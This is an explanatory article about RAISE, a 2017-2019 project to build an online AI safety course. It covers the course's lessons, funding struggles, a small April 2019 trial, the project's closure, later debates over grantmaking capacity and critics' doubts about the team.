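# The 2019 closure of RAISE, an online AI safety course project, and the lessons drawn from it

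## What was RAISE, and what had it built by spring 2019?

RAISE, short for Road to AI Safety Excellence, was a small project that tried to build an online course in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It ran from June 2017 to June 2019. Its founder, Toon Alfrink, was a bachelor's student in the Netherlands who had helped start a Dutch group for readers of LessWrong, a site with long-running discussions of human reasoning and the dangers of AI. Alfrink wanted the course to take newcomers to research level. RAISE was an early attempt at field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of the people in a field rather than doing the research oneself. By spring 2019 the team had published two short tracks of lessons and part of a mathematics curriculum.

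### The announcement of June 2017

The project began under another name, AASAA, for Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. In *Announcing AASAA*, posted on LessWrong, Alfrink put the whole field at about 50 researchers and called it "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that it lacked able people more than it lacked anything else. (A commenter asked for evidence, and the reply pointed to a statement from November 2015.)

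Alfrink had met intelligent people who felt that AI was urgent and would have changed careers to work on it, but who were not managing to. He argued that to reach research level, they had to learn each idea from the paper in which it first appeared, and that those papers were "undistilled", meaning that nobody had rewritten them as explanations for learners. Most people did this reading alone, with no one to answer questions, and those who finished it still had no assurance that their work would be useful or would earn them a salary. Only people with a high tolerance for risk, or a very good safety net, could commit to this. Alfrink thought it a mistake to expect everyone else to behave like these first entrants. He proposed a tested and clearly marked path, the company of other learners, and explanations good enough to make the learning easy.

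A course could help with the papers, and study groups attached to it could help with the isolation. It could not create jobs, and the announcement offered little on that part of the problem.

RAISE planned first to distil the field into a free-standing online course, "Introduction to AI safety", and then to use the course as a proof of concept to persuade universities to teach the subject. Alfrink reasoned that most academics meet their topic as students and stay with it, so early exposure might bring many of them into AI safety, but he noted that someone should check this assumption. Someone replying for the project in the comments conceded that the university phase was "still a bit vague" and said the team was working only on the course for the time being.

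When the team asked for donations about nine months later, under its new name, RAISE, it told readers that academia was not fit to give the field the attention it deserved. A project member, speaking informally, gave the reasons in a comment: degrees last a fixed number of years regardless of how much there is to teach, Dutch students work perhaps 15 hours a week when the stakes called for 60 or more, and academics have no time to write good explanations. The commenter said it took at least five years to get from secondary school to useful work, and guessed that two would be enough. The commenter did not object to helping people already in universities, but thought that reforming the institution would take too much effort.

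### Turning papers into lectures

The team decided to cover one subfield at a time and began with corrigibility, the study of how to build an AI that accepts correction or shutdown by its operators. This is difficult because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The team found nine papers in or near the subfield, published from 2008 to 2018.

The LessWrong wiki page *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, which the team maintained in early 2018, describes how they produced the course. Volunteers met weekly as a study group, because even they found the material hard to master alone, and used the meetings to develop the course content. They summarised the papers, drew mind maps of how the ideas connected, then settled on a set of videos and drafted a script for each. The lecturer, Robert Miles, known for his YouTube channel on AI safety, went over each draft with a content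 developer and changed it to his liking before filming. He worked at a lightboard, a pane of glass that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera, which Alfrink had travelled to London to help build. In separate meetings, members wrote assignments for the finished videos and tried them out on one another. The course would alternate video segments of three to six minutes with questions that software could mark.

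The team chose to take the ideas in existing papers apart and explain each one afresh, because it believed a good explanation adds shortcuts that the original lacks. An early draft had copied the papers' structure, which would have been quicker. The choice was defensible on quality grounds, but it meant that every lesson started with original writing on a subject the writers were still learning.

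By the time of its fundraiser in about March 2018, the group had produced 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts and 4 recorded paper presentations. It had developed one finished prototype lesson from this material. A commenter who tried the lesson came away with a higher opinion of the project and called it a decent introduction to *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about when a robot would let a human turn it off.

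The lesson had taken roughly three months, with each volunteer giving about four hours a week. The wiki page names thirteen study group members. Full attendance, which the group did not have, would have supplied 52 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Alfrink recalled in his *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) that more than 80 people had signed up to volunteer and that most of them never showed up consistently. As a result, according to the fundraising post, the organisers kept stopping to induct new people, could not plan because they did not know who would attend, and could judge the quality of someone's work only after much of it had been added to the rest.

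The three-month figure somewhat overstated the time a lesson took, since the team had also done about 60% of the work on six or seven more. Even so, RAISE expected to need another six months to finish corrigibility and five years or more to cover all of AI safety. It wanted to finish in two years at most, spending no more than three months on a unit the size of corrigibility. To do so, it would have to work at least two and a half times as fast without letting the quality drop.

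RAISE expected funding to close the gap. The first $30,000 would cover a year of a content developer at two days a week, a software developer at one day a week, payment for Miles and one manager, and $2,400 of miscellaneous expenses. A second $30,000 would pay the rest of the management team, bring in an animator for one day a week, and give each developer one more day. Even with both targets met, the content developer would have worked only three days a week. RAISE estimated that it could use well over $200,000 before returns began to diminish. Its stated ambitions included a campus, a talent agency that would measure research ability, and free housing for the best students.

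The team ended the same appeal with a pep talk, assuring readers that the work was not hard because one person at a university often puts a course together in weeks. That is hard to reconcile with three months for a single lesson. A university teacher usually starts with a textbook and a settled syllabus, and RAISE was trying to write both.

### The prerequisites track

While the corrigibility scripts waited for filming, the team took on a second product. Many would-be learners lacked the mathematics to follow AI safety papers, and RAISE had long wanted a preparatory track for them. Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built one in 2015 and abandoned it. In *Soon*, Alfrink, Veerle de Goederen and colleagues (2018) announced that the two had joined forces with RAISE, bringing at least 20 weeks of material, and that a module would appear every Friday from 4 May 2018. The schedule soon became fortnightly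 because the study group adding content could not keep up without cutting corners.

Unlike the filmed lectures, these modules assigned selected sections of existing textbooks and ended with exercises that students could use to check their knowledge or show that they could skip the level. RAISE aimed to teach four fifths of the relevant concepts by covering a fifth of a bachelor's degree. In *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1*, for instance, students learned to translate informal arguments into formal logic, test whether an argument is valid, and explain how to prove a statement of the form "if A, then B".

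After about four months of writing new levels, the team paused to revise the old ones. RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* described the changes in February 2019. The first level had contained 45 pages of reading and could take a beginner ten hours, so the team split it up. The team also added problems and worked solutions to the lessons. Previously, students had to find exercises in the textbooks, some of which gave no answers. In July 2019 RAISE posted the whole curriculum, which had 20 levels, 13 of them available as online lessons. It ran from basic logic and set theory through computability (the theory of what any computer can and cannot calculate) to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what formal systems can prove.

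That is a respectable course in the foundations of mathematics, but it prepared students for only one area of AI safety. This was "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents for which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was then known. The topics were of no use for safety work on machine learning, as RAISE noted. The choice of topics was partly accidental, because one of the people building the track had an academic background purely in the foundations of mathematics, as they explained in a comment. The team meant to add machine learning later but never did.

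### Blackpool

In July 2018 RAISE reported that its fundraiser had brought in roughly $10,000, a third of the first target and enough to keep a small team in the San Francisco Bay Area going for a month. So it decided to move somewhere cheap. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), had used money he made in cryptocurrency to buy a hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in the north of England. According to its own fundraising post, the EA Hotel gave people working on effective altruism projects free room and board and a stipend, which cost the hotel about £6,000 per resident per year. It housed around 20 of them.

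RAISE planned to move its content team to the hotel in September 2018. Until then, by Alfrink's account, donations had covered about one full-time equivalent (FTE) at a low wage. Because of the fundraising, he spent nearly all his time on overhead and could review little of what the others wrote. At the hotel the team grew to about four FTE and output rose sharply. This is the clearest evidence in the project's history that it had been slowed by having too few people able to work on the lessons all day, since the subject was as difficult as before and the cash had hardly grown.

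The EA Hotel's January 2019 census of residents describes the team. Davide Zagami, a computer engineering graduate who was teaching himself AI safety, led content development. Hoagy Cunningham, who had a degree in politics, philosophy and economics and was teaching himself mathematics and computer science, adapted other people's writing for the teaching platform. Alfrink also managed the hotel part time. The team was capable but still early in learning the subject it was teaching. Linda Linsefors, a more experienced researcher with a doctorate in physics and a past internship at MIRI, lived in the same house and gave the team detailed feedback on the course, according to a later appeal by the EA Hotel.

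### The lessons of March and April 2019

On 26 February 2019, RAISE announced its minimum viable product (MVP), the first version complete enough for real users. The MVP had two tracks, and the prerequisites guides continued alongside them. The volunteers had spent most of the project's first months on corrigibility, but it was not one of the two tracks.

The team itself distilled one track, on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from research papers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines it, instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It is attractive for AI safety because people find it hard to write down what they want, and a machine might infer it by watching them. But many different reward functions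 fit the same behaviour, a problem called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action then does worse than another, and it gives no information about what the person wanted.

According to RAISE's list of posts, the eight lessons built on this difficulty. The first set out the problem, and the second covered watching an agent in several environments, which makes a wrong guess about its goals more likely to show. The third covered feature matching, which looks for behaviour that agrees with the demonstrator's on average in chosen respects, such as a driver's speed or distance from the kerb. *IRL 3/8* (RAISE, 2019) supplied extra material for this lesson on support vector machines, a standard method of classification. Lessons four and five covered two methods based on probability, maximum entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL. In its simplest form, maximum entropy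 IRL makes the probability of a course of action proportional to the exponential of its reward, which allows for human error and assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Bayesian IRL keeps a whole distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. The last three lessons covered systems that question a human, cooperative IRL (in which a human and a robot work towards a reward that only the human knows), and a method that trains a machine to imitate behaviour without first working out a reward.

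The team largely adapted the other track from a sequence of LessWrong posts by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In this scheme, a person breaks a hard task into parts and hands them to copies of an AI assistant, so that together they do better than either could alone. A new model then learns to reproduce the combined performance quickly. It becomes the next assistant, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that the AI grows more capable while what it learns is still based on human judgement. Cunningham moved the posts to the platform and added exercises, and the track went out in four weekly batches between 7 and 28 March.

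RAISE published the IRL lessons between 4 March and 22 April, each on its scheduled Monday except the fifth, which came three days late. It advised students to set aside a full day a week for each track, or about twelve days of study for the two together. The team also recruited a panel of testers to interview about where they got confused. When a reader asked in March what students could expect to know by the end, a full-time content developer replied in the comments on RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* that the aim was to give them almost the same understanding as reading the papers, in less time. Early figures suggested that the lessons were quicker than finding and reading the right papers, but the team was still testing whether they taught the average student as much.

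## Why did RAISE close?

RAISE tested its lessons on students in April 2019 and found no benefit. The project had stopped by the end of June. One observer later attributed the closure to the test result, but Alfrink gave other reasons. Two funders had turned him down, he had come to think the course was less important, and he was tired.

### The April trial

RAISE reported the result to LessWrong readers on 3 June and blamed the design of the trial. Few people had taken part, their results varied widely, and the team had tested participants' knowledge only after the course. A funder had set a one-month deadline, which the team thought made testing beforehand nearly impossible. The last lessons of the course were also still coming out that month.

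A score at the end of a course does not show how much the course taught, because a student who gets 70 out of 100 may have started at 30 or at 70. One way to address this is to compare the students with similar people who did not take the course, since differences in prior knowledge tend to average out. This is less reliable when the groups are small.

RAISE did not report the size of its trial or any scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose ten people take the course and ten do not, and scores within each group have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(20²/10 + 20²/10), or about 9 points, and the groups would have to differ by about 19 points to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. A course that raised scores by 10 points on average would fail that test a little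 over 80% of the time, and one that taught nothing would fail it 95% of the time. Because both would probably fail, a failed test is almost no help in telling a useful course from a useless one.

Testing people beforehand lets the researcher subtract what each person already knew. If that cut the standard deviation to 8 points, a study would detect the same ten-point gain about three times in four, even with groups of ten.

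The team also could not tell how much people were using the lessons, because the teaching software was too immature to report it. The team wrote that if work on the course continued, the first task would be to find out how students were progressing through it.

### From the refusals to the post-mortem

Before the launch, Alfrink thought the best way to win funding was to build a good course and let people see it. He wrote in his *RAISE post-mortem* that after the launch he could not dismiss a negative signal so easily. He received two. A major AI safety research organisation, which asked not to be named, ended what he called its experimental funding of RAISE. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within effective altruism, declined his application.

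He gave no date for either refusal. When the team wrote on 3 June, it mentioned only the LTFF's refusal and was still recruiting. It planned to set the course aside for a year of research and consulting on AI safety education, and it offered newcomers free lodging at the EA Hotel but no salary. RAISE stopped operating that month. The research organisation may have withdrawn after the team wrote but before RAISE closed, which would help explain the quick reversal, but the plan had also met heavy criticism.

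The post-mortem followed on 24 November 2019, according to LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page. By then, Alfrink had started working as a software developer at a Dutch government bank.

In the meantime, a simpler explanation had appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, posted on 4 September, Leong (2019) took it as known that RAISE shut down because its trial "didn't show any significant improvement". Alfrink did not mention the trial in the post-mortem. In June, the team had reported the trial and then written that "other developments" had drawn its attention away from the course.

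Leong's version could still be partly right. A funder had set the deadline for the trial, presumably to help it decide whether to keep funding RAISE, and a funder then stopped. Alfrink did not say whether this was the same funder or whether the trial's result influenced the decision. If the result did, the funder was relying on a trial that could not have answered the question.

### The reasons Alfrink gave

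RAISE never had more than two months' funding in hand, and it had none left when Alfrink quit. The team wrote in June that the lack of money had crippled its long-term decisions and pushed it towards quick results that would show its value, though it said this pressure might have been healthy in some ways.

But lack of money does not fully explain the decision. The hotel was housing and feeding the team, and the June plan assumed people would work without pay. Alfrink also turned down a tentative offer of a personal grant, for what he called career-strategic reasons. He could probably have kept some version of the project going for a while.

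The refusals seem to have mattered at least as much for what he inferred from them. He took them as clear signs that established people in AI safety did not think RAISE was worth funding, and he asked why. In a separate conversation, an insider told him that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. The insider said that it already had a lot of low-quality research, and that making it easier to reach a research-level understanding would not raise the standard.

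The insider's argument is incomplete, because making the existing papers easier to learn does not oblige anyone to accept worse work, and researchers who know the literature ought to make fewer elementary mistakes. The worry holds if the people a course brings in are mostly weaker than those who would have got through the papers alone. Alfrink had assumed the reverse in 2017, when he argued that the lonely and risky route into the field was putting off capable people. Neither he nor the insider had data on it.

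Still, the conversation affected Alfrink, who wrote that he had "updated towards RAISE not being as important as I thought". He also wrote that he was quite tired, and he did not rank his reasons.

It is unclear how much learners wanted the course. Alfrink reported a lot of encouragement, most of it from people who hoped to learn AI safety, but the project's absent volunteers had already shown that people who expressed support did not always follow through. He had no usage figures, so he could not say how many people studied the lessons. The last lesson's announcement on LessWrong received two points and no comments, but this is weak evidence of low demand because the post was only a link to the teaching platform.

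The other question is whether the field needed more entrants, which learners' eagerness could not answer. The insider doubted that it did, but there was no consensus. In the spring of 2019 the LTFF gave $25,000 to AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together to work on projects. The camp's application described the field as "talent-constrained".

### Two accounts of one conversation

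After the LTFF turned RAISE down, Alfrink asked one of its grantmakers what version of the project the fund would support, and he described the answer twice.

In June, the team wrote that the grantmaker considered improving the route into AI safety important but hard. According to the team, the grantmaker thought that going with the first idea that sounded good, an online course, would be "a lucky shot if it worked", and that someone should think about the bigger picture first. The team concluded that it had been wrong to assume funders would take it seriously only if it produced concrete results. It also thought the advice matched what it would have liked to do with unlimited funding, which was to spend six months studying what the field needed and getting to know the people in it.

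In November, Alfrink wrote that the people he spoke to strongly agreed with RAISE's vision but thought the core product "wasn't coming together" well enough to justify more work on it. They had tentatively offered a grant to him personally, on the condition that he use it to step back and work out what AI safety needed.

Both accounts include the advice to stop and think, but the June version leaves out any criticism of the lessons and presents an offer to one person as a new direction for the organisation. The November version is probably closer to what the grantmaker meant. In June the team was looking for recruits and had a reason to hear encouragement, while by November Alfrink had no project to protect. A commenter who was very likely the grantmaker also objected to the June plan at once, saying that it misrepresented the advice.

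### Sound verdict or failure of vetting?

Funders may reject a project because they have judged it inadequate, or because they lack the time or knowledge to judge it. Alfrink wrote about the second possibility in *EA is vetting-constrained*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 9 March 2019, while RAISE was still publishing lessons. He posted it under the name "EA person" and explained in the comments that he had not wanted to endanger projects he was associated with by criticising people who might fund them. He acknowledged that he had written it after readers received it well.

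He argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people who could not find work in it. He guessed that 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ them, and he knew at least five of the founders. He thought these organisations might be unfunded because grantmakers had high standards, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation. Grantmakers might also have too few staff to vet projects and their teams, which would make it safer to wait or to fund someone established. He expected that both explanations were partly true, but he thought the standards were too high and wanted far more vetting.

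Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. When an unnamed startup pressed for feedback on its rejection, the funder replied that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied more on references. Another startup approached at least four grantmaking organisations. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not replied. Alfrink also cited a fund payout that had gone entirely to safe bets, but a commenter pointed out that it dated from August 2018 and that the next two had included less established projects.

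The grantmakers who replied only partly agreed with him. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that support effective altruism itself, had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare for vetting. She had funded perhaps a quarter of the applications and was reasonably confident that about half fell short. She often looked further into the borderline quarter, which confirmed her first impression. She wrote that the shortage in her area was of mentoring and active searching for projects, but that other areas differed.

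Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, called Alfrink's diagnosis "somewhat directionally correct". In her experience, the easy grants had already been made, and each new one took more effort because the case was confusing, the team was inexperienced or the project needed a different focus. She suspected that lowering the bar for funding would do harm but said she could not easily explain why. Jan Kulveit, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers had to consult on anything ambitious. Another commenter was not persuaded, because venture capitalists successfully back companies without being leading experts in their fields.

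Standards and vetting are hard to separate in this debate. One commenter observed that how much vetting a funder needs depends on its standards, ranging from none if it has no standards to a point where no amount is enough.

The LTFF's report *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) covered 21 grants worth $875,150, with a payout date of 21 March. RAISE probably applied in this round, because the refusal came after its launch and before June. Three established organisations received $250,000 between them, and the remaining $625,150 went to 18 individuals and smaller projects, including $39,000 for Robert Miles, RAISE's lecturer, to make videos about AI alignment. So the fund did not refuse newcomers on principle or object to explaining AI safety to a wider audience.

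The report also supports some of Alfrink's complaint about capacity. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund managers, recommended $10,000 for a person's self-study, though he said he had not had time to look into the reviews of that person's work in detail. He accepted less checking because the grant was the smallest of the round. He was also unsure whether he had seen significant positive outcomes from past years of AI Safety Camp. RAISE was therefore competing with projects that had not proved their results either, and the fund's managers were choosing largely on their impressions of people.

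Habryka also wrote that funders in effective altruism tended to give organisations little feedback, whether they funded or rejected them, usually because they lacked time. His long explanations were an attempt to do better, but they concerned successful applications, and Alfrink had to ask for feedback.

This evidence makes it unlikely that RAISE failed because funders overlooked it. One funder had supported the project before deciding to stop, and a grantmaker at another discussed it with Alfrink. They judged that this team was not producing a good enough course, which seems reasonable given what they could see, although they had no sound measurement of learning. They did not find that an online course could never work. The worse failure of vetting may have been that RAISE went on for nearly two years before any funder told its founder plainly that they did not believe in the product.

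### An hour a month

Alfrink came to a similar view. On 14 December 2021 he returned to the comments under *EA is vetting-constrained* and recalled that one person from Berkeley had been funding RAISE near its end. About once a month they talked for an hour about whether the funding should continue. When the funder stopped believing in the project, he ended the funding, which finally gave Alfrink a clear enough signal to give up. Alfrink wrote that he didn't know when he would have stopped without those talks.

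He contrasted this with a recent application to another fund, which he had given a 20% chance of approval. The fund rejected it without giving reasons, and he valued that reply at about 0.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a coin toss. His figure follows from the standard formula, −log₂ p, which gives 0.32 bits for an outcome with a probability of 80%. He could not tell from the rejection whether the fund disliked the idea, the team or the budget.

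He proposed a "subscription model", in which funders would train more grantmakers and let each make exploratory grants without a committee. The first grant would be easy to get but short. Grantmaker and grantee would talk after every grant period, and the funding would stop as soon as the grantmaker lost faith. A founder who had been cut off would have to wait before applying with something new, so that nobody could live off first grants.

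The proposal would have got RAISE an honest opinion sooner, but short renewable grants would also have kept its runway short, which Alfrink blamed for much of its trouble. The April trial shows what can happen when a funder wants an answer within a month. A funder could avoid this by discussing the work monthly while committing money for six months or a year. Alfrink compared the proposal to his job, where his boss reviewed his work about once a month, but an employee in that position does not have to raise next month's salary.

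For a round the size of the LTFF's, 21 conversations a month would take only about 250 hours a year, or six or seven weeks of one person's full-time work. If Kulveit was right about what was in short supply, it would be harder to find someone whose opinion is worth having.

### Small projects in 2026

AI safety has far more money now, and people still disagree about whether it has too few grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) wrote in May that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funder, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions unspent for another year. The organisation was putting more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, and had closed one of its open calls for proposals because it lacked the staff to do both. A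 founder like Alfrink, with his own idea and no reputation, depends on such calls.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that another funder moved millions after temporary evaluators had spent a month or two on the applications. He could not see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more people if that worked. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which did not look like a shortage to him. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the ratio was not the relevant measure, because much of the job was now creating new projects.

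Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, also doubted that evaluators' hours were the main constraint. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), he put more weight on the community's ability to notice important ideas that others underrated, and he thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this judgement.

These objections mostly concern how to spend very large sums. There is more agreement that funders serve small projects badly. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, wrote that the field lacked grantmaking capacity, especially for smaller opportunities, and announced a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Lowe Lundin, who runs the LTFF's successor, argued in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that large funders can rarely evaluate grants of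 that size or answer within weeks. Brooks and Lundin were both promoting new funding schemes, so they had a reason to say there was a gap.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, reported that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly took months, and attributed part of the problem to the application itself. An applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and be the right person to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all of this at once. Kim proposed that funders publish worked-out plans, then look for people to carry them out. RAISE is a fair example of this difficulty. In June 2019 its team thought the LTFF objected to the idea of a course, but by November Alfrink thought the objection was to how they had carried it out.

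Lundin's fund takes applications at any time and aims to answer them quickly. It will publish examples of what it funded and why, but Lundin did not promise to explain its refusals.

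## What did critics think was wrong with the project?

In September 2019, Leong asked on the EA Forum about RAISE, mainly about why some people had doubted the project's goal from the start. Leong suggested that they might have feared the field would grow too much, disliked the choice of topics, or believed that anyone able to contribute significantly would not need a course. Four people answered within a day. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF and a commenter called Larks mainly doubted the team, while Peter McCluskey and Rohin Shah raised doubts that would also apply to some other courses. Readers had asked RAISE similar questions in 2017 and 2018.

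### Teaching without research experience

Habryka wrote that the people at RAISE did not seem to have done any alignment research (research on how to make an AI's goals match what people intend) or to have the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this had led them to teach "the obvious things" instead of the useful ones.

Habryka's argument assumes that people learn which ideas matter by doing research. An outsider can find the published papers and standard textbooks but can't easily tell which ones a working researcher would skip. Habryka gave no examples, so his claim is hard to check. It applies best to the prerequisites track, since its topics partly followed one team member's own studies. It applies less well to the lessons on iterated distillation and amplification, because they came from an active researcher, Paul Christiano.

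RAISE relied on outside researchers for some of the judgement it lacked. Alfrink recalled in his *RAISE post-mortem* that researchers readily gave helpful advice on which topics to cover, and he thanked Shah and the researcher Richard Ngo, among others, for outsized contributions. But someone still had to turn the advice into lessons and notice when a lesson missed the point. Alfrink admitted that he had started without much technical understanding of AI safety, so Habryka was probably right about the team. Habryka also had a good impression of Alfrink and thought the project had promise, but he added that few people had the skills to carry it out.

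If most of those few are researchers, teaching a course takes time away from their research. Readers of *Announcing AASAA* had already argued in 2017 about whether researchers should teach. Alfrink had linked to an article on "research debt", the extra work that poor explanations create for everyone who comes later. One commenter agreed that the debt was huge, but said that the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained part-time. The commenter suggested that MIRI make its researchers spend half their time writing explanations. Someone replied that universities do much the same and end up with lecturers who hate teaching. Another reader thought that people who excel at research usually do not excel at explaining it.

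Nobody in that exchange had evidence beyond personal experience. By Alfrink's count, the whole field had about 50 researchers, so moving ten of them to half-time teaching would have cut its research time by a tenth. Assigning what researchers have already written, as a later course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, did, takes less of their time.

Other courses have drawn complaints about their choice of material too. Lens Academy, a later project promoting its own course, complained in *Superintelligence risk education that scales* that most introductory teaching covers many topics shallowly, and that people often finish it unable to explain why alignment is hard. This complaint would not fit RAISE, which spent eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning alone, but it suggests that even course designers disagree about what is useful.

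### The roadmap

Larks looked up old notes and reported having thought that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and its roadmap was "poorly calibrated", meaning that its forecasts were a bad guide to what the team would achieve.

Larks gave no figures, but RAISE's own support the criticism. In 2018 the team hoped to finish each unit within three months, on a budget that would have paid for about 1.8 FTE plus Robert Miles's lectures. At the EA Hotel it had about four FTE. If it moved there in September 2018 as planned, it took seven to eight months to finish two tracks, or nearly four months each. So it was slower than it had hoped, with about twice the staff. The comparison is rough because the team was also working on the prerequisites track, though one of the two finished tracks largely reused Christiano's posts.

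In the comments on the post-mortem, a reader asked Alfrink why the project had seemed a good idea. He replied that he had been naive about the work involved. As a student assistant, he had seen a professor plan a course the day before it started, but that professor had a syllabus and a well-understood subject. Alfrink had also visited Berkeley, where people were talking about a prediction that the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, was 15 years away. He felt he had to start something at once. The project was meant to be small, and each expansion had seemed logical at the time.

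All of this concerns how one team planned its work. A different team could have set itself a smaller course or a longer schedule.

### Could a course teach people to ask new questions?

McCluskey more or less accepted Leong's suggestion that capable people would not need a course. He expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who generate new paradigms or ask questions nobody has thought of, and he thought those skills were hard to teach. He had the impression that RAISE was trying to produce "typical MIRI researchers". He wrote that MIRI needed atypically good researchers and would gain little from someone struggling to become a typical one.

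Ngo found the phrase odd, because he thought most of MIRI's researchers were unusually good compared with researchers in general. He asked whether McCluskey meant people typical of AI researchers, or thought that more people as good as MIRI's existing staff would add little. McCluskey answered that he meant someone good enough to look like a MIRI researcher but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. He had been pessimistic about how well MIRI chose its staff. But if MIRI was good at telling strong applicants from weak ones, he expected it would not hire RAISE's graduates.

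On McCluskey's view, RAISE could not do MIRI much good, because MIRI would either reject the graduates or hire them by mistake. This argument depends on the graduates being weak, and McCluskey gave no evidence that they would be.

The meaning of "average" also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of ten researchers produces 91 units of useful work a year and the other nine produce one unit each. The average is 10 units, so a newcomer with average output would raise the total by 10%, while one who resembled the other nine would raise it by 1%. McCluskey's conclusion makes sense if research output is about this uneven and a course mostly produces people like the nine.

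His impression of RAISE was only partly accurate. The prerequisites track prepared students for MIRI's kind of work, but the two tracks RAISE launched in March 2019 taught inverse reinforcement learning and Christiano's scheme, neither of which was part of MIRI's programme.

The point about new questions does not depend on MIRI and would apply to almost any introductory course. A commenter discussing the prerequisites track made the same point, saying there were many resources on logic and machine learning but no good ones on working out what questions to ask. This commenter thought RAISE was teaching only the background.

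Still, people with original ideas need to know which questions others have already tried to answer, and a course could help them find out sooner. It might also keep some able people from giving up on the lonely route Alfrink described. McCluskey gave a good reason to think a course would not be enough to produce the best researchers, but it could still help some of them start.

### Mathematical knowledge and mathematical thinking

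Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest of new work, was more sympathetic. He favoured helping newcomers get up to speed and thought this accounted for much of the newsletter's value. He was less excited about courses in prerequisite mathematics. Such courses already existed, and he thought that mathematical thinking was extremely useful but mathematical knowledge mostly was not. He guessed that the knowledge was not that useful even for MIRI-style work.

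When asked to explain the difference between mathematical knowledge and mathematical thinking, Shah used Pythagoras's theorem. Knowing that a² + b² = c² for the sides of a right-angled triangle is mathematical knowledge, while being able to prove it from first principles takes mathematical thinking. The thinking doesn't have to involve proofs or even formulas. Shah also counted working out that outliers affect a mean more than a median. The mean and median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3, but if the 5 becomes 100, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3. Someone who understands why will be suspicious of averages even in subjects that no course has covered.

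This criticism applies to the prerequisites track and to any similar course, but not to an introduction that requires little mathematics. It is only partly fair to the track, which also taught students to construct proofs.

The team was not trying to replace existing mathematics courses. One of the people building the track said using the existing resources was like being given a map of a whole mountain range and told to get to the top. He wanted to show each learner the easiest trail from where they stood. One commenter thought an undergraduate degree gave enough background for machine learning safety work, but agreed that such a guide could help working professionals who were no longer at university.

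### Who needed the help?

The project's case depended on a shortage of talent, and a reader of *Announcing AASAA* asked for evidence of the shortage. Alfrink answered with a quotation from November 2015. It described two academic centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, that had raised large grants but might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Other wealthy donors wanted to pay for researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to gain and few people were interested.

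Alfrink pointed out that the quotation was old and asked whether he should change his view. The person who replied guessed that top-level talent was hard to get but that more people might be capable of doctoral research, and had gathered from one conversation that doctoral positions were very competitive.

A field can lack experienced researchers while many beginners compete for its junior posts. Alfrink himself had noted in *EA is vetting-constrained* that effective altruism had more talented people than jobs. If the same was true of AI safety, a course would at first have increased competition for junior posts. It might have eased the shortage of experienced researchers only years later, if its students found somewhere to gain experience.

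In 2018 a commenter on the fundraising appeal asked why RAISE wanted to help effective altruists change careers rather than make it easier for computer science PhD students to work on AI safety. The commenter also asked why RAISE needed a campus when universities already existed. A project member replied that both approaches were valid but that universities were too hard to reform.

That answered the question about the campus better than the one about PhD students. Doctoral students already have technical training, a supervisor and often an income, much of what Alfrink said newcomers lacked. Helping them choose a safety topic would not require reforming a university. In 2017 another reader had similarly suggested a list of safety topics for bachelor's and master's theses. The objection about PhD students would apply to any course for people outside universities, but those people would get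 little from a programme for doctoral students.

### The plan to become consultants

The team justified its June 2019 plan for a year of consulting by arguing that effective altruism was "missing a management layer". In its view, people were planning careers, starting organisations and doing research, but few were working out how these efforts should fit together and telling others which roles to fill. The team considered 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the only group doing such work across organisations, and cited how seriously the movement took its advice as evidence. The team had also counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of them unaware of others.

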